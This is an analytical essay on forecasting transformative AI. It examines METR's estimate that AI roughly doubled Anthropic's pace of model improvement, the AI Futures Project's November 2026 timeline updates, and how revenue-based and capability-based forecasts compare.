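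An example with made-up proportions shows how large the difference can be. Suppose researchers spend half their time coding, and algorithmic progress depends equally on labour and computing power for experiments, so that multiplying labour by four only doubles algorithmic progress. Suppose also that half of all AI progress comes from better algorithms and half from larger training runs, which AI doesn't speed up.

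| What AI speeds up | Total research labour | Algorithmic progress | Overall progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, by 1.7x | 1.26x | 1.12x | 1.06x |
| Coding, until it takes no time at all | 2x | 1.41x | 1.21x |
| All research labour, by 1.7x | 1.7x | 1.30x | 1.15x |
| All research labour, by 5.8x | 5.8x | 2.4x | 1.7x |
| All research labour, by 12x | 12x | 3.5x | 2.2x |

With these proportions, a coding uplift of 1.7x makes AI progress only 6% faster. For progress to be 1.7x as fast, AI must multiply all research labour almost sixfold, and no amount of faster coding can do that alone. If experiments depend more on computing power than the example assumes, as Erdil believes, labour must increase even more.

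The proportions also affect how to read staff surveys, because staff could honestly report being several times more productive while their company's progress sped up by much less.

### What METR found at Anthropic

METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic trying to measure the acceleration directly, and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on November 5. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free tokens.

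Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the data METR could use included benchmark scores for unreleased models, the efficiency of algorithms over time, training computation, headcount, staff surveys and spending on AI agents. METR also held about 15 interviews.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3x or 3x.

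The main public evidence is the 1.9x speedup (95% confidence interval 1.5x to 2.8x) in Anthropic's gains on its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that, by METR's comparison, Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before it.

The unreleased models make a noticeable difference. The documentation for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 had given a figure of 1.7x. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR says its own estimate is higher because it includes newer models. Mowshowitz thinks the released models alone could still fit a single jump at Mythos, with the rate of progress otherwise unchanged, but that the unreleased ones rule this out.

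Other ways of analysing the scores give from 1.1x to 2.9x, according to Bot Mutiny. Including models from every developer gives 1.4x. METR suggests that the index may have understated Anthropic's earlier progress, which would make the recent growth look too fast. Alternatively, other developers may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, in which case Anthropic's trend would be the better guide to its progress.

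Infobae reports two more reasons the estimate could be too high. The index consists of tasks that are easy to check, and progress from 2023 to 2025 might have been unusually slow, which would make almost any later rate look like an acceleration.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Applying that share to the 1.9x on the index gives

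1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.7x

which is the AI-attributable acceleration that Lifland and colleagues use in their forecasts. The same share of METR's wider range gives 1.2x to 2.6x, and the figure for all developers gives 1.3x.

METR was confident that faster growth in training computation hadn't caused the acceleration. That doesn't prove that AI did, because a few unusually good ideas could have had the same effect. METR thinks causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025, and that AI's share has grown since.

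Staff said that AI mostly helps human researchers and that its fully autonomous contributions are still secondary, though METR saw signs that these would soon play a larger part. The Indian Express reports that in informal Slack polls, users of Anthropic's best internal model estimated they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5.

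METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and individual productivity isn't the same as company-wide progress, but found them consistent with AI doubling the pace of progress. In the example above, multiplying all labour by 12 gives a similar speedup of 2.2x. But the speedup falls to about 1.6x if labour's weight in algorithmic progress is 30% instead of half, so the polls can't confirm METR's estimate.

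### What outsiders can check

Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Readers can see the index but must trust METR on much of the rest. METR says much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that its researchers and Anthropic's are uncertain how to combine it.

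In a post reproduced by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing the causes of the speedup would give away commercial secrets and show other companies how to go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and said Anthropic would publish its own analysis.

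Anthropic's public statements may have understated how much AI speeds up its research, whereas sceptics usually suspect AI companies of exaggerating. In its August risk report, Anthropic said publicly that AI had not yet made its research twice as fast. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2x and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher, although it thought the estimate more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97x from one of the indicators in that version. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's judgement that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration.

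Whether the figure is just above or below 2x hardly affects a forecast, but it matters for Anthropic's safety commitments. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

METR's figures cover only one company. *2027*, a post by the blogger therandomarchivist, reports that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors in October that AI was already improving the company's training and release speed. It also says OpenAI has rated its GPT-6.2 Astra model "High" for AI self-improvement. Neither statement gives a speedup factor to compare with Anthropic's.

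### The November 2026 forecasts

Five days after METR's report, the AI Futures Project responded by sharply shortening its timelines. Kokotajlo had previously given a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) before 2029, and Lifland's median had been around 2030. All the forecasters now thought SAR would probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development substantially. They put the chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) before 2028 at 35–65%.

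They had not expected an acceleration of 1.7x. Even in Kokotajlo's version of the August model, it had less than a 4% chance of happening by November. So they adjusted the model and also tried several simpler extrapolations.

| Method | What it extends | Date for SAR |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | The recent rate of AI progress, with no further speedup | July or September 2027 |
| Labour uplift | The speedup that staff report | Mid-2028 |
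| Automation levels | The share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Uplift per ECI point | The factor by which each extra point raises uplift in software research | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's toy model | AI improving its own software | 2027 |
| Filtered AI Futures Model | Simulations that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The research taste method is a simplified version of the AI Futures Model. It estimates when AI will choose and interpret experiments well enough for a SAR, assuming that progress continues at its recent rate with no further speedup from automation. The estimate is July or September 2027, depending on whether the calculation allows for uncertainty in its inputs.

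The latest date comes from extrapolating staff's own estimates of labour uplift. Lifland and colleagues think assuming steady exponential growth may be too cautious here, but they acknowledge that staff may overestimate the uplift.

Anthropic publishes the data for the automation method. In September it said that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. The forecast date depends on how a forecaster extends those two points. If the share keeps rising by 25 percentage points every six months, it reaches 90% in late 2027. If instead the ratio of Claude-led work to other work keeps multiplying at the same rate, the share follows an S-shaped curve and reaches 90% in early 2027. Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, got results between these two, with Claude leading the research by mid-2027 and automation plausibly almost complete by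 the end of the year.

However, Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, and humans supervise even the work that Claude leads. Claude could lead every task and still not be a SAR, which has to be more useful on its own than the world's best researchers are without AI.

The ECI-based method starts from the observation that each additional ECI point must recently have raised research uplift by a larger factor than earlier points did. If that factor keeps growing linearly and the staff's reports of past uplift are accurate, SAR arrives in December 2027. If AI instead provided no meaningful speedup until a year ago, the date is July 2027.

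Davidson's model gives superintelligence in about a year, so SAR would have to come in 2027. But the one-year estimate applies only if a software-only singularity happens, and Erdil and other sceptics dispute that it will.

For the last method, the AI Futures Project ran its existing model with many combinations of inputs and kept only the runs in which AI-attributable acceleration was 1.7x in November 2026. Half of those runs reach SAR by February 2027. SAR comes this early because in most of these runs AI already has good research taste by September, equal to a median human researcher's in the middle run. Few of the original runs matched METR's estimate, so the February date depends on combinations of inputs that the forecasters had considered unlikely.

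Also requiring an acceleration of 1.2x in May moves the date later, because it implies that progress has been speeding up less steeply. If the acceleration rose from 1.2x to 1.7x in six months, the part added by AI grew from 0.2 to 0.7, doubling about every 3.3 months. That rate is very uncertain. If METR's lower figure of 1.3x for overall progress is right, and AI again accounts for 80% of the increase, the added part grew only from 0.2 to 0.24 and takes almost two years to double. With METR's higher figure of 3x, it grew to 1.6 and doubles every two months.

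### Reasons for later dates

Mowshowitz also thinks timelines should be shorter, but he puts the chance of a SAR in 2027 at somewhat less than 50%. Without a slowdown, he would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to a SAR existed by the end of 2028. He worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome instead of one possibility. He notes that small differences in how fast progress accelerates can change the date greatly.

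He also argues that METR's report should not have changed people's minds so much, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing this acceleration for months. Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15x to 1.3x in 2026. His estimate of labour uplift, 1.7x, gives the lower figure in the earlier example. Someone who already believed the companies would have had less reason to revise their forecast in November, and Mowshowitz says he changed his only slightly.

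The agreement among the AI Futures Project's methods is weaker evidence than it appears from the table, because most of them share data. The pace of progress, the automation levels and the staff surveys all come from Anthropic. If the index overstates how much faster Anthropic's models are improving, several of the dates are too early. The project also wrote its update quickly and called its analysis of why the August model had failed highly preliminary.

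Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that extrapolations from ECI overstate what AI can do in real research, though he uses little data from Anthropic because it has published less than OpenAI.

Limits that haven't mattered so far could also slow progress. METR found no evidence that algorithms, computing power or data would hold Anthropic back much over the next 12 months. But it isn't confident in that finding, and its understanding of the possible limits changed several times as it got more information. Halstead had suggested in August that AI's poor judgement about what is true, or its failure to do what its users want, might limit uplift even if its technical skill kept growing.

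Weak research taste is another possible limit, but it may not last long. NDTV's *AI Could Start Improving Itself By 2027* (2026) describes TasteVal, a P-Zero Research benchmark of eight tasks from real AI development, such as preparing training data. AI's taste in experiments, as measured by TasteVal, has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The best model, Opus 5.5, beat the baseline set by 24 human experts at about a thirtieth of their average cost per attempt. Partly because of this result, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark moved his expected date for AI that can fully build its own successors from 2028 to 2027.

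TasteVal tests whether a model can design experiments and interpret the results, but not whether it can choose a problem worth working on. Results are much less encouraging on a different Anthropic benchmark, which tests taste in AI safety research. In his November 19 roundup, Mowshowitz reports that once a shortcut is removed, models' scores on the benchmark have been falling, in some cases to below chance. He suggests that the questions may have no objectively right answers, and that newer models may simply disagree with the people who wrote them. If so, the falling scores are weak evidence that the models' taste is getting worse, but it would also be hard to tell when an AI had become better than the best human researchers at choosing what to study.

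## How the two kinds of forecast have fared

Forecasters have mostly underestimated AI revenue. Their capability forecasts have erred in both directions, usually by less. The forecast dates for milestones such as the Automated Coder (AC) have not yet arrived, so anyone scoring these forecasts can only check the data series that lead up to them.

### One survey with both kinds of question

The fairest comparison comes from people who forecast both revenue and capabilities at the same time. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes a survey in which 421 people predicted the state of AI at the end of 2025. The AI Digest, an online publication, ran the survey from November 30, 2024 to January 20, 2025. Half of the respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, so the group already expected fast progress.

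Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares forecasters' median answers with the outcomes. The revenue question covered the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI.

| Question | Level given in the survey | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55%, later 72% | 88% | 81% |
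| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 2%, later 24% | 40% | 41% |
| Revenue | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

Revenue came out at almost twice the median forecast. That error is hard to compare with a miss of 20 percentage points on Cybench, but respondents could also give a range that they were 80% sure would contain the result. For each benchmark, between 70% and 87% of those ranges contained the result, compared with only 58% for revenue.

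The revenue miss looks less exceptional when the misses are measured in time. Revenue grew 4.8x over the year, and at a steady growth rate it would have passed the forecast $16 billion about five months early. If Cybench scores rose along the S-shaped curve that the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses, they passed the forecast 62% about six months early. So the worst benchmark forecast, the one for Cybench, was about as far off as the revenue forecast, though most of the other benchmark forecasts were much closer.

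About half of the error in the revenue forecast came from an outdated starting value. The survey's starting value of $4.7 billion used an OpenAI figure from August 2024, but Epoch AI puts the total at the end of that year at about $6.4 billion. The median respondent in effect multiplied the starting value by 3.4, and the same multiple applied to $6.4 billion gives $22 billion. The rest of the error came from revenue growing faster than the median respondent expected.

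Ajeya Cotra finished third of the 421 participants, but wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that she had "completely bombed" the revenue question. Her forecast of about $17 billion was too low, and she was too optimistic about almost every benchmark. Forecasters are usually criticized for the opposite errors, underrating test scores and overrating usefulness.

Respondents overestimated at least one of AI's effects outside the laboratory. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did. People who expected machines to outdo humans at everything by 2030 forecast the benchmark results about as accurately as those who expected it later.

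Cotra's forecasts of both kinds for 2026 have so far been too low. Her end-of-year medians were a 50% time horizon of 24 hours and $110 billion in annualized revenue for the same three companies. OpenAI and Anthropic alone had reached $131 billion by the end of October, and press reports of METR's November results describe models finishing tasks that take a person about a working week. Her other capability median, an ECI of 169, would require a gain of 15 points over the year, roughly the index's usual pace. In January the AI Futures Project announced a 2026 forecasting survey covering benchmarks, revenue, uplift and public opinion, but nobody can score it until the year is over.

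### Revenue forecasts against late 2026

FutureSearch, a forecasting company that co-wrote parts of *AI 2027*, published a detailed revenue forecast called *OpenAI Revenue Projections to 2027* (2025). It describes how OpenAI's revenue could grow from about $7 billion a year in early 2025 to $99 billion by June 2027. FutureSearch offered this as a possible path, not as its median forecast. About two-thirds of the revenue would come from AI agents that take over whole jobs or large parts of them, a business that would have to grow 125-fold.

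The next table shows what this path and the main extrapolations implied for autumn 2026. The calculations assume a constant growth rate for FutureSearch's path and an initial rate of 1.9x a year for Erdil's middle and exponential curves.

| Forecast | Date | Revenue counted | Implied level | Actual level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil, linear | April 2025 | Nvidia | $300 billion | $463 billion |
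| Erdil, middle | April 2025 | Nvidia | $445 billion | $463 billion |
| Erdil, exponential | April 2025 | Nvidia | $490 billion | $463 billion |
| Greenblatt, 3x a year | 2025 | AI companies | $87 billion | $131 billion |
| FutureSearch | 2025 | OpenAI | $53 billion | $50 billion |
| *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, 4.1x a year | December 2025 | Leading AI companies | $65 billion | $131 billion |
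| Larsen, 10x a year | Early 2026 | Anthropic | $68 billion | $81 billion |

Only Erdil's linear curve has clearly failed, and he thought it too pessimistic when he drew it. Nvidia's revenue lies between his other two curves, which are still only about 10% apart, less than the company grows in an ordinary quarter. The gap widens to about 50% by early 2028, so it will take at least another year of data to distinguish a forecast of transformative AI in the early 2030s from one in the 2050s.

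Greenblatt's 3x growth rate was too low. Revenue is now four to five months ahead of his curve, even though his $20 billion starting value was probably too high for mid-2025. The AI Futures Project's forecast fell short by a factor of two in less than a year, and more than half of the shortfall came from its starting value of $20 billion. Epoch AI later put the total at the start of 2026 at $30 billion. As with the survey, the problem is that revenue figures reach the public late, and when an industry quadruples in a year, a figure a few months old is badly wrong.

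FutureSearch's forecast of OpenAI's total revenue has held up well so far, but OpenAI would have to double its revenue by June 2027 to reach the forecast's $100 billion, and its run rate barely grew in October and November. Anthropic will probably reach $100 billion first, and would do so around the end of January even at its slower autumn pace. FutureSearch was less accurate about where the revenue would come from. It dismissed direct sales of model access to developers as a major source of growth, but Anthropic earned 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 from usage-based billing, mostly for tokens.

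Caution about revenue growth was reasonable in 2025. *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* cites data from the investor ICONIQ showing that once a fast-growing software company's revenue passes $50 million, its growth rate tends to fall by a third to a half with every doubling. Anthropic grew by about 800% in 2025 and has since doubled its revenue three more times, which by this rule should have cut its growth to between 100% and 240% a year. Its growth sped up during the first half of 2026, but from the end of July to the end of October it grew at an annual rate of about 140%, so the slowdown may only have been delayed.

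### The grading of AI 2027

In 2021 Kokotajlo published a scenario for the following five years, which Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* judged remarkably accurate. Two of the errors it lists were events that came earlier than he expected. He predicted that the United States would restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and that AI would beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in late 2022.

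*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, predicted both revenue and capabilities. Its scenario moves faster than its authors' median forecasts, so actual progress can be slower than the scenario without proving those forecasts wrong.

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, February 2026) gave each numerical prediction a pace, where 100% means that events kept up with the scenario and 50% means that they moved half as fast. The overall pace, averaged across categories of prediction, was about 65%. The 15 individual predictions have a higher mean (75%) and median (84%) because seven of them concerned computing power, which was mostly on schedule.

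| Prediction in *AI 2027* | Scenario | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best SWE-bench Verified score, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's valuation reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's annualized revenue, 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's annualized revenue, 2026 | $55 billion | $81 billion by October |

Revenue was the only series clearly ahead of the forecast. Whether time horizons kept pace depends on which version of the forecast is used. METR's 80% horizon was moving at 1.04x the pace of a central trajectory from the model behind the scenario, but at only 0.66x the pace of the line in the published graph, which contained an error.

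The forecast for AI's speedup of software research scored badly because, by February, the forecasters had lowered their estimate of the speedup at the start of the scenario. Their new figure for the end of 2025 was about the same as their old figure for April, so the measured pace was low, though the speedup may have grown as fast as they predicted.

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project regraded the scenario and got 70–90%. Some of the improvement came from dropping the old benchmark predictions, including the SWE-bench miss, and the computing predictions for late 2025. The worst remaining miss was on public concern about AI, which had barely risen in the survey chosen to measure it. In the discussion of the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo relayed the objection that this prediction doesn't belong in a score used to forecast when AC will arrive, since public worry doesn't make AI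 improve faster. Leaving it out would have moved that forecast earlier.

Three months later, the speedup went from one of the worst results to one of the best. In *AI 2027*, AI makes software research 1.9x as fast by the end of 2026, which makes overall progress 1.45x as fast if half of it comes from better software. Lifland and colleagues inferred a 1.7x acceleration from METR's report and put it about five months ahead of the scenario.

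Measured by time horizons, however, progress is behind the scenario. The trajectory that matched the scenario had an 80% horizon of about three working weeks by the end of 2026. If models now have a 50% horizon of one working week, and their 80% horizon is a quarter as long, then their 80% horizon is about ten hours. That is more than three doublings short, or about a year of progress at the recent rate. A reader could therefore judge the scenario's dates too early or too late, depending on which capability measure they trust.

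The August model is a more serious miss, because it was intended as a forecast and not as a fast scenario. Even Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive, gave the 1.7x acceleration less than a 4% chance. A forecaster who makes 25 such predictions should expect about one surprise of that size, but this one concerned the quantity on which most of the forecast depends. Whether the model missed also depends on METR's estimate. If the true acceleration is at the bottom of METR's range, the forecast was not wrong.

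Greenblatt has reported an error in the same direction. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he writes that the 50% horizon on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check is about 20 times as long as on METR's tasks, whereas he had expected it to be four times as long. At one doubling every four months, the difference between his expectation and the result equals nine months of progress. He puts the horizon on ordinary tasks inside AI companies at a half or a third of the horizon on METR's tasks.

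Judgements about which forecasts were right have also changed. The model behind *AI 2027* predicted AI somewhat better than an Automated Coder by December 2028, but Lifland's own median was 2030. In August 2026 he wrote that 2030 looked more accurate, but by November he expected a Superhuman AI Researcher, a more demanding milestone, in 2027.

### When three methods give one date

The August update derived the date of AC separately from time horizons, coding uplift and revenue. In Kokotajlo's version, all three gave nearly the same date. He said he had guessed the inputs without working out the results in his head, and he became slightly more confident in his forecast.

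He had some reason to, because each method needs a different threshold, and a bad guess at any one of them could have put that method's date years away from the others. The agreement is also relevant to the dispute over whether time horizons will grow superexponentially, because the uplift and revenue methods gave a similar date and depend much less on the answer.

But the three methods rely on mostly the same model. Each one sets only the level of effective compute that AC requires, and the model then uses a single forecast of effective compute to find when AI reaches that level. The model also treats ECI as a linear function of the logarithm of effective compute, with ECI at 161 in August and rising 15 points a year. Kokotajlo's median for AC was 15 months away, which at that rate means an ECI of about 180. If progress slowed to 10 points a year, the wait would grow to 22 or 23 months,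 regardless of which method had produced the 180. Because an error in the trend would shift all three dates together, comparing them can't reveal it.

The inputs also came from the same person. Someone who feels that AC is a year or two away may choose a revenue level and an uplift that fit that view, without doing any arithmetic. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that its forecasters might have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views, and that Lifland looked at the results of the simple uplift model before setting his uplift inputs. The medians in the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* are consistent with such bias. Kokotajlo's three methods nearly agreed, while the forecasters' overall medians ran from November 2027 to January 2030, so the choice of forecaster seems to have mattered more than the choice of series to extend.

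A standard formula shows how quickly shared errors reduce the value of agreement. If n estimates are equally reliable, and the correlation between the errors of any two is ρ, together they are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent estimates. Three estimates with a correlation of 0.7 are worth 1.25. With a correlation of 0.5 they are worth 1.5, and only with no correlation are they worth three. Nobody has measured the correlation here, but a common trend and a common author make a high value likely.

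Kokotajlo counted the grading of *AI 2027* as further support. At 75% of the scenario's pace, AC would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60%, in early 2028. The grades include revenue, time horizons and uplift, so they aren't a fourth independent method. The agreement among the methods also didn't prevent the surprise in November, which affected the model that all three relied on.

### What two or three years of data can show

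The combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew 3.1x in 2024, 4.7x in 2025 and at an annual rate of 5.9x in the first ten months of 2026. If these are three independent draws from a fixed distribution of growth rates, a standard 95% confidence interval for the typical rate runs from about 2x to 10x a year. Revenue would grow from $131 billion to Greenblatt's $2 trillion in four years at the bottom of that interval and in 14 months at the top. Even this calculation favors extrapolation, because it assumes that growth has no tendency to slow.

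The revenue misses are also not independent of one another. OpenAI's run rate grew from about $5.5 billion at the end of 2024 to $50 billion in late 2026, or 3.2x a year, which is close to what Greenblatt assumed for the whole industry. Nearly all of the revenue above forecast came from Anthropic. The misses therefore mostly show that forecasters underestimated one company, some of whose growth came at OpenAI's expense, and are weaker evidence that they underestimate AI revenue in general.

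Capability forecasters have little more evidence to work with. METR's series goes back to 2019, but the faster pace behind the shortest timelines began only in 2024. New data have also done little to resolve disagreements among people who study them closely. In August a reader pointed out that Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecast dates for Top-Expert-Dominating AI had not converged as those dates approached, and Lifland called this somewhat concerning.

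These scores also don't test the thresholds, the levels of revenue or capability that would mark transformative AI. A forecaster could predict the next year's revenue and benchmark scores correctly every year, but set the thresholds wrong and miss the arrival of transformative AI by decades. Respondents to the AI Digest survey predicted RE-Bench scores almost perfectly, but Epoch AI notes that the benchmark's tasks are much tidier than real AI research, so a high score doesn't mean that AI can automate that research. Moravec's incorrect prediction of human-level AI by 2010 is one of the few milestone forecasts whose date has passed.

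## What each method can reveal about the main disagreements

Two forecasters can accept the same revenue figures and benchmark scores and still predict dates for transformative AI that are decades apart. Most of the gap comes from disagreement about four questions: whether AI can automate AI research before it automates the wider economy, whether software progress can then keep accelerating without more hardware, how long businesses take to adopt AI, and whether current methods lack an ability that transformative AI will need.

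### Whether AI research comes first

Erdil doesn't expect AI research to be much easier to automate than remote work in general, because the job involves a lot of messy detail besides writing code and interpreting results. Lifland expects AI companies to automate coding first. In a podcast interview recorded in 2026, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, he put the median time from an Automated Coder (AC) to Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) at about 15 months.

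If Erdil is right, AI will become useful in research at about the same time as in accounting, law and administration, so by the time it can replace researchers, it should already be earning enormous sums from other work. If Lifland is right, AI could replace researchers while its revenue is still a few hundred billion dollars a year and most occupations have changed little. Total revenue will therefore show who was right only once AI has automated research. A breakdown of revenue by occupation would be useful sooner, because Erdil's view implies that AI will spread well beyond coding before it automates research.

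Capability data bear on this question more directly, but they are hard to interpret. Financial Express reports Anthropic's claim that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its codebase in September 2026. Over the previous year, Anthropic's staff grew by about 170%, to 5,300. Neither figure settles the dispute, because writing code is only part of the job Erdil describes, and a company whose researchers have become more productive has good reason to hire more of them.

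A better test would compare AI's success at real research tasks with its success at real tasks in other office jobs. OpenAI has published success rates for research tasks of different lengths. If it did the same for tasks in its legal and finance departments, forecasters could see whether AI was improving faster at research.

### Whether software progress can run away

Once AI can do AI research, better software lets the same chips run more and better AI researchers, which improve the software further. A software-only singularity happens if this loop keeps speeding up.

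Erdil thinks it would probably fizzle out for lack of computing power and data for experiments. He also questions whether software progress can be separated from hardware. Many important software improvements seem to work only in large training runs, and researchers need a lot of computing power to discover them. If companies stopped adding hardware, they might stop finding such improvements.

A formula that Greenblatt has used puts numbers on the first of these objections. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, gives it as

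pace of software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research computing power)^0.45

By this formula, ten times as much labour makes progress 3.5 times as fast if computing power is fixed. Erdil gave a 10% chance to progress becoming ten times as fast while computing power no more than doubles. If computing power doubles, the formula implies that this speedup takes about 37 times as much labour. With exponents of 0.3 for labour and 0.7 for computing power, it takes about 430 times as much. If experiments are a strict bottleneck, no increase in labour can produce the speedup.

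Whether the speedup continues also depends on how quickly new improvements get harder to find. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and doubling the efficiency of its software doubles the number of AI researchers. By Greenblatt's formula, research then goes 2^0.55, or 1.46, times as fast. If the next doubling of efficiency takes 1.2 times as much research as the last, it takes only 0.82 times as long, and progress keeps accelerating. If it takes 1.7 times as much research, it takes 1.16 times as long, and progress slows down. The break-even point, where each doubling takes as long as the last, is 1.46 times as much research, or 1.23 times if labour's exponent is 0.3 instead of 0.55.

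Lifland accepts that diminishing returns could slow the loop, but thinks a very fast loop is plausible given his estimates. When he spoke to AXRP, his median time from AC to superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task, was two years. He gave about a one-in-five chance that it would take ten years or more. He expects the loop to be faster if AC arrives soon, because an early AC would show that AI needs less computing power and algorithmic progress than many people think.

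Erdil is less certain than his conclusion suggests. He calls his arguments against a software-only singularity "not very strong" and thinks one is about as likely as not if they fail. If it can happen only when they fail, the 10% probability he gives it implies a 20% chance that his arguments fail.

To test these two views, a forecaster needs to know both how fast AI improved and how much computing power went into research. If Lifland is right, progress should keep speeding up even at a company whose research computing power has stopped growing. If Erdil is right, progress should speed up when the company buys more computing power for research and slow again when it can't buy more.

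Tadepalli applies this reasoning to METR's guess that AI caused about 80% of Anthropic's recent acceleration. If AI makes researchers more productive, Anthropic has a strong incentive to buy more computing power for their experiments. Counting that extra computing power separately reduces AI's share to less than half. The acceleration due to AI would then be less than 1.45x instead of 1.7x, using the same arithmetic as the AI Futures Project.

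Anthropic's accounts give this some support. Its spending on computing for purposes other than serving customers rose about fivefold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. That would explain an acceleration only if the spending had grown more slowly before. METR was confident that faster growth of training runs hadn't caused the speedup, but companies also use computing for experiments. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who also found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. They left open how much of it came from AI.

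How long the acceleration can compound depends on its source. Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Acceleration that depends on buying more computing power can't compound for long, because the supply of chips grows much too slowly to sustain it.

### Where revenue falls short

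Lifland and Greenblatt think that extrapolating revenue mostly does not address the main point of disagreement. In their view, it shows only that very short timelines, under about four years, are at least plausible.

AI revenue could triple every year until 2028 in two different scenarios. In the first, companies then automate AI research and progress accelerates rapidly. In the second, experiments limit the pace of progress and AI spreads through the economy over decades. Customers buy the same products in both scenarios until 2028, so revenue figures from before then cannot distinguish between them.

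Even after 2028, revenue could be misleading, because a company that has automated its research may move chips from serving customers to research. Serving customers accounted for at most 27% of Anthropic's computing costs in the first half of 2026, so moving all of those chips would increase its research computing by up to 37%. If people still supplied the labour, progress would be at most 15% faster by Greenblatt's formula, a small gain for giving up all its revenue. But if AI did the research, the extra chips would also run more AI researchers, and progress would be up to 37% faster, which makes the move more attractive. If a company moved only some of its chips, its revenue could level off just as its AI was improving fastest.

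An illustrative calculation shows how little revenue growth should affect someone's view of this crux. Suppose a forecaster gives a 25% chance that automated research will set off runaway progress within a few years. The forecaster thinks revenue had a 60% chance of tripling this year if so, and a 50% chance if not. After revenue triples, the probability becomes

0.25 × 0.6 / (0.25 × 0.6 + 0.75 × 0.5) = 29%

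Three such years in a row would raise the probability of runaway progress from 25% to only 37%, even if each year counted as independent evidence. If the forecaster instead learned that research had kept speeding up without extra computing power, and considered this four times as likely if runaway progress was coming as if it was not, that one observation would raise the probability from 25% to 57%.

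### The case for revenue

Revenue also has the advantage that companies can't easily game it. A developer can raise a model's benchmark score by training it on similar tasks, without making it more useful, but customers will stop paying for a model they don't find useful. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* gives an example from 2018, when language models beat people on a test of reading comprehension but were still useless for most tasks. A forecaster looking at revenue would not have thought they could replace human readers.

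Some people also prefer revenue because its threshold seems clearer. They reason that AI that earns about as much as the whole economy must have transformed it. Lifland considers the threshold for time horizons about as good, though both are hugely uncertain. He also points out that predicting when AI revenue growth will slow requires thinking about capabilities anyway.

Companies can inflate revenue too, but so far the effects have been small compared with revenue growth. Success rates on employees' real tasks, like OpenAI's, have some of the advantages of both revenue and capability data. They measure useful work, and a company can collect them before it sells a model. But the company also chooses which tasks to count and what to publish.

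### How long adoption takes

Revenue is more informative than benchmark scores about how quickly businesses adopt AI, because the scores would look the same whether adoption was fast or slow. If businesses adopt AI quickly, revenue should jump soon after each better model comes out and level off when models stop improving. If they adopt it slowly, revenue should keep rising for years even without better models.

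The number of large Anthropic customers has grown about as fast as the company's total revenue. Financial Express reports that more than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 over the year to September 2026, up from more than 950 a year earlier. More than half of these customers used both Anthropic's developer platform and at least one of its own applications in the third quarter, up from around 30% at the end of 2025.

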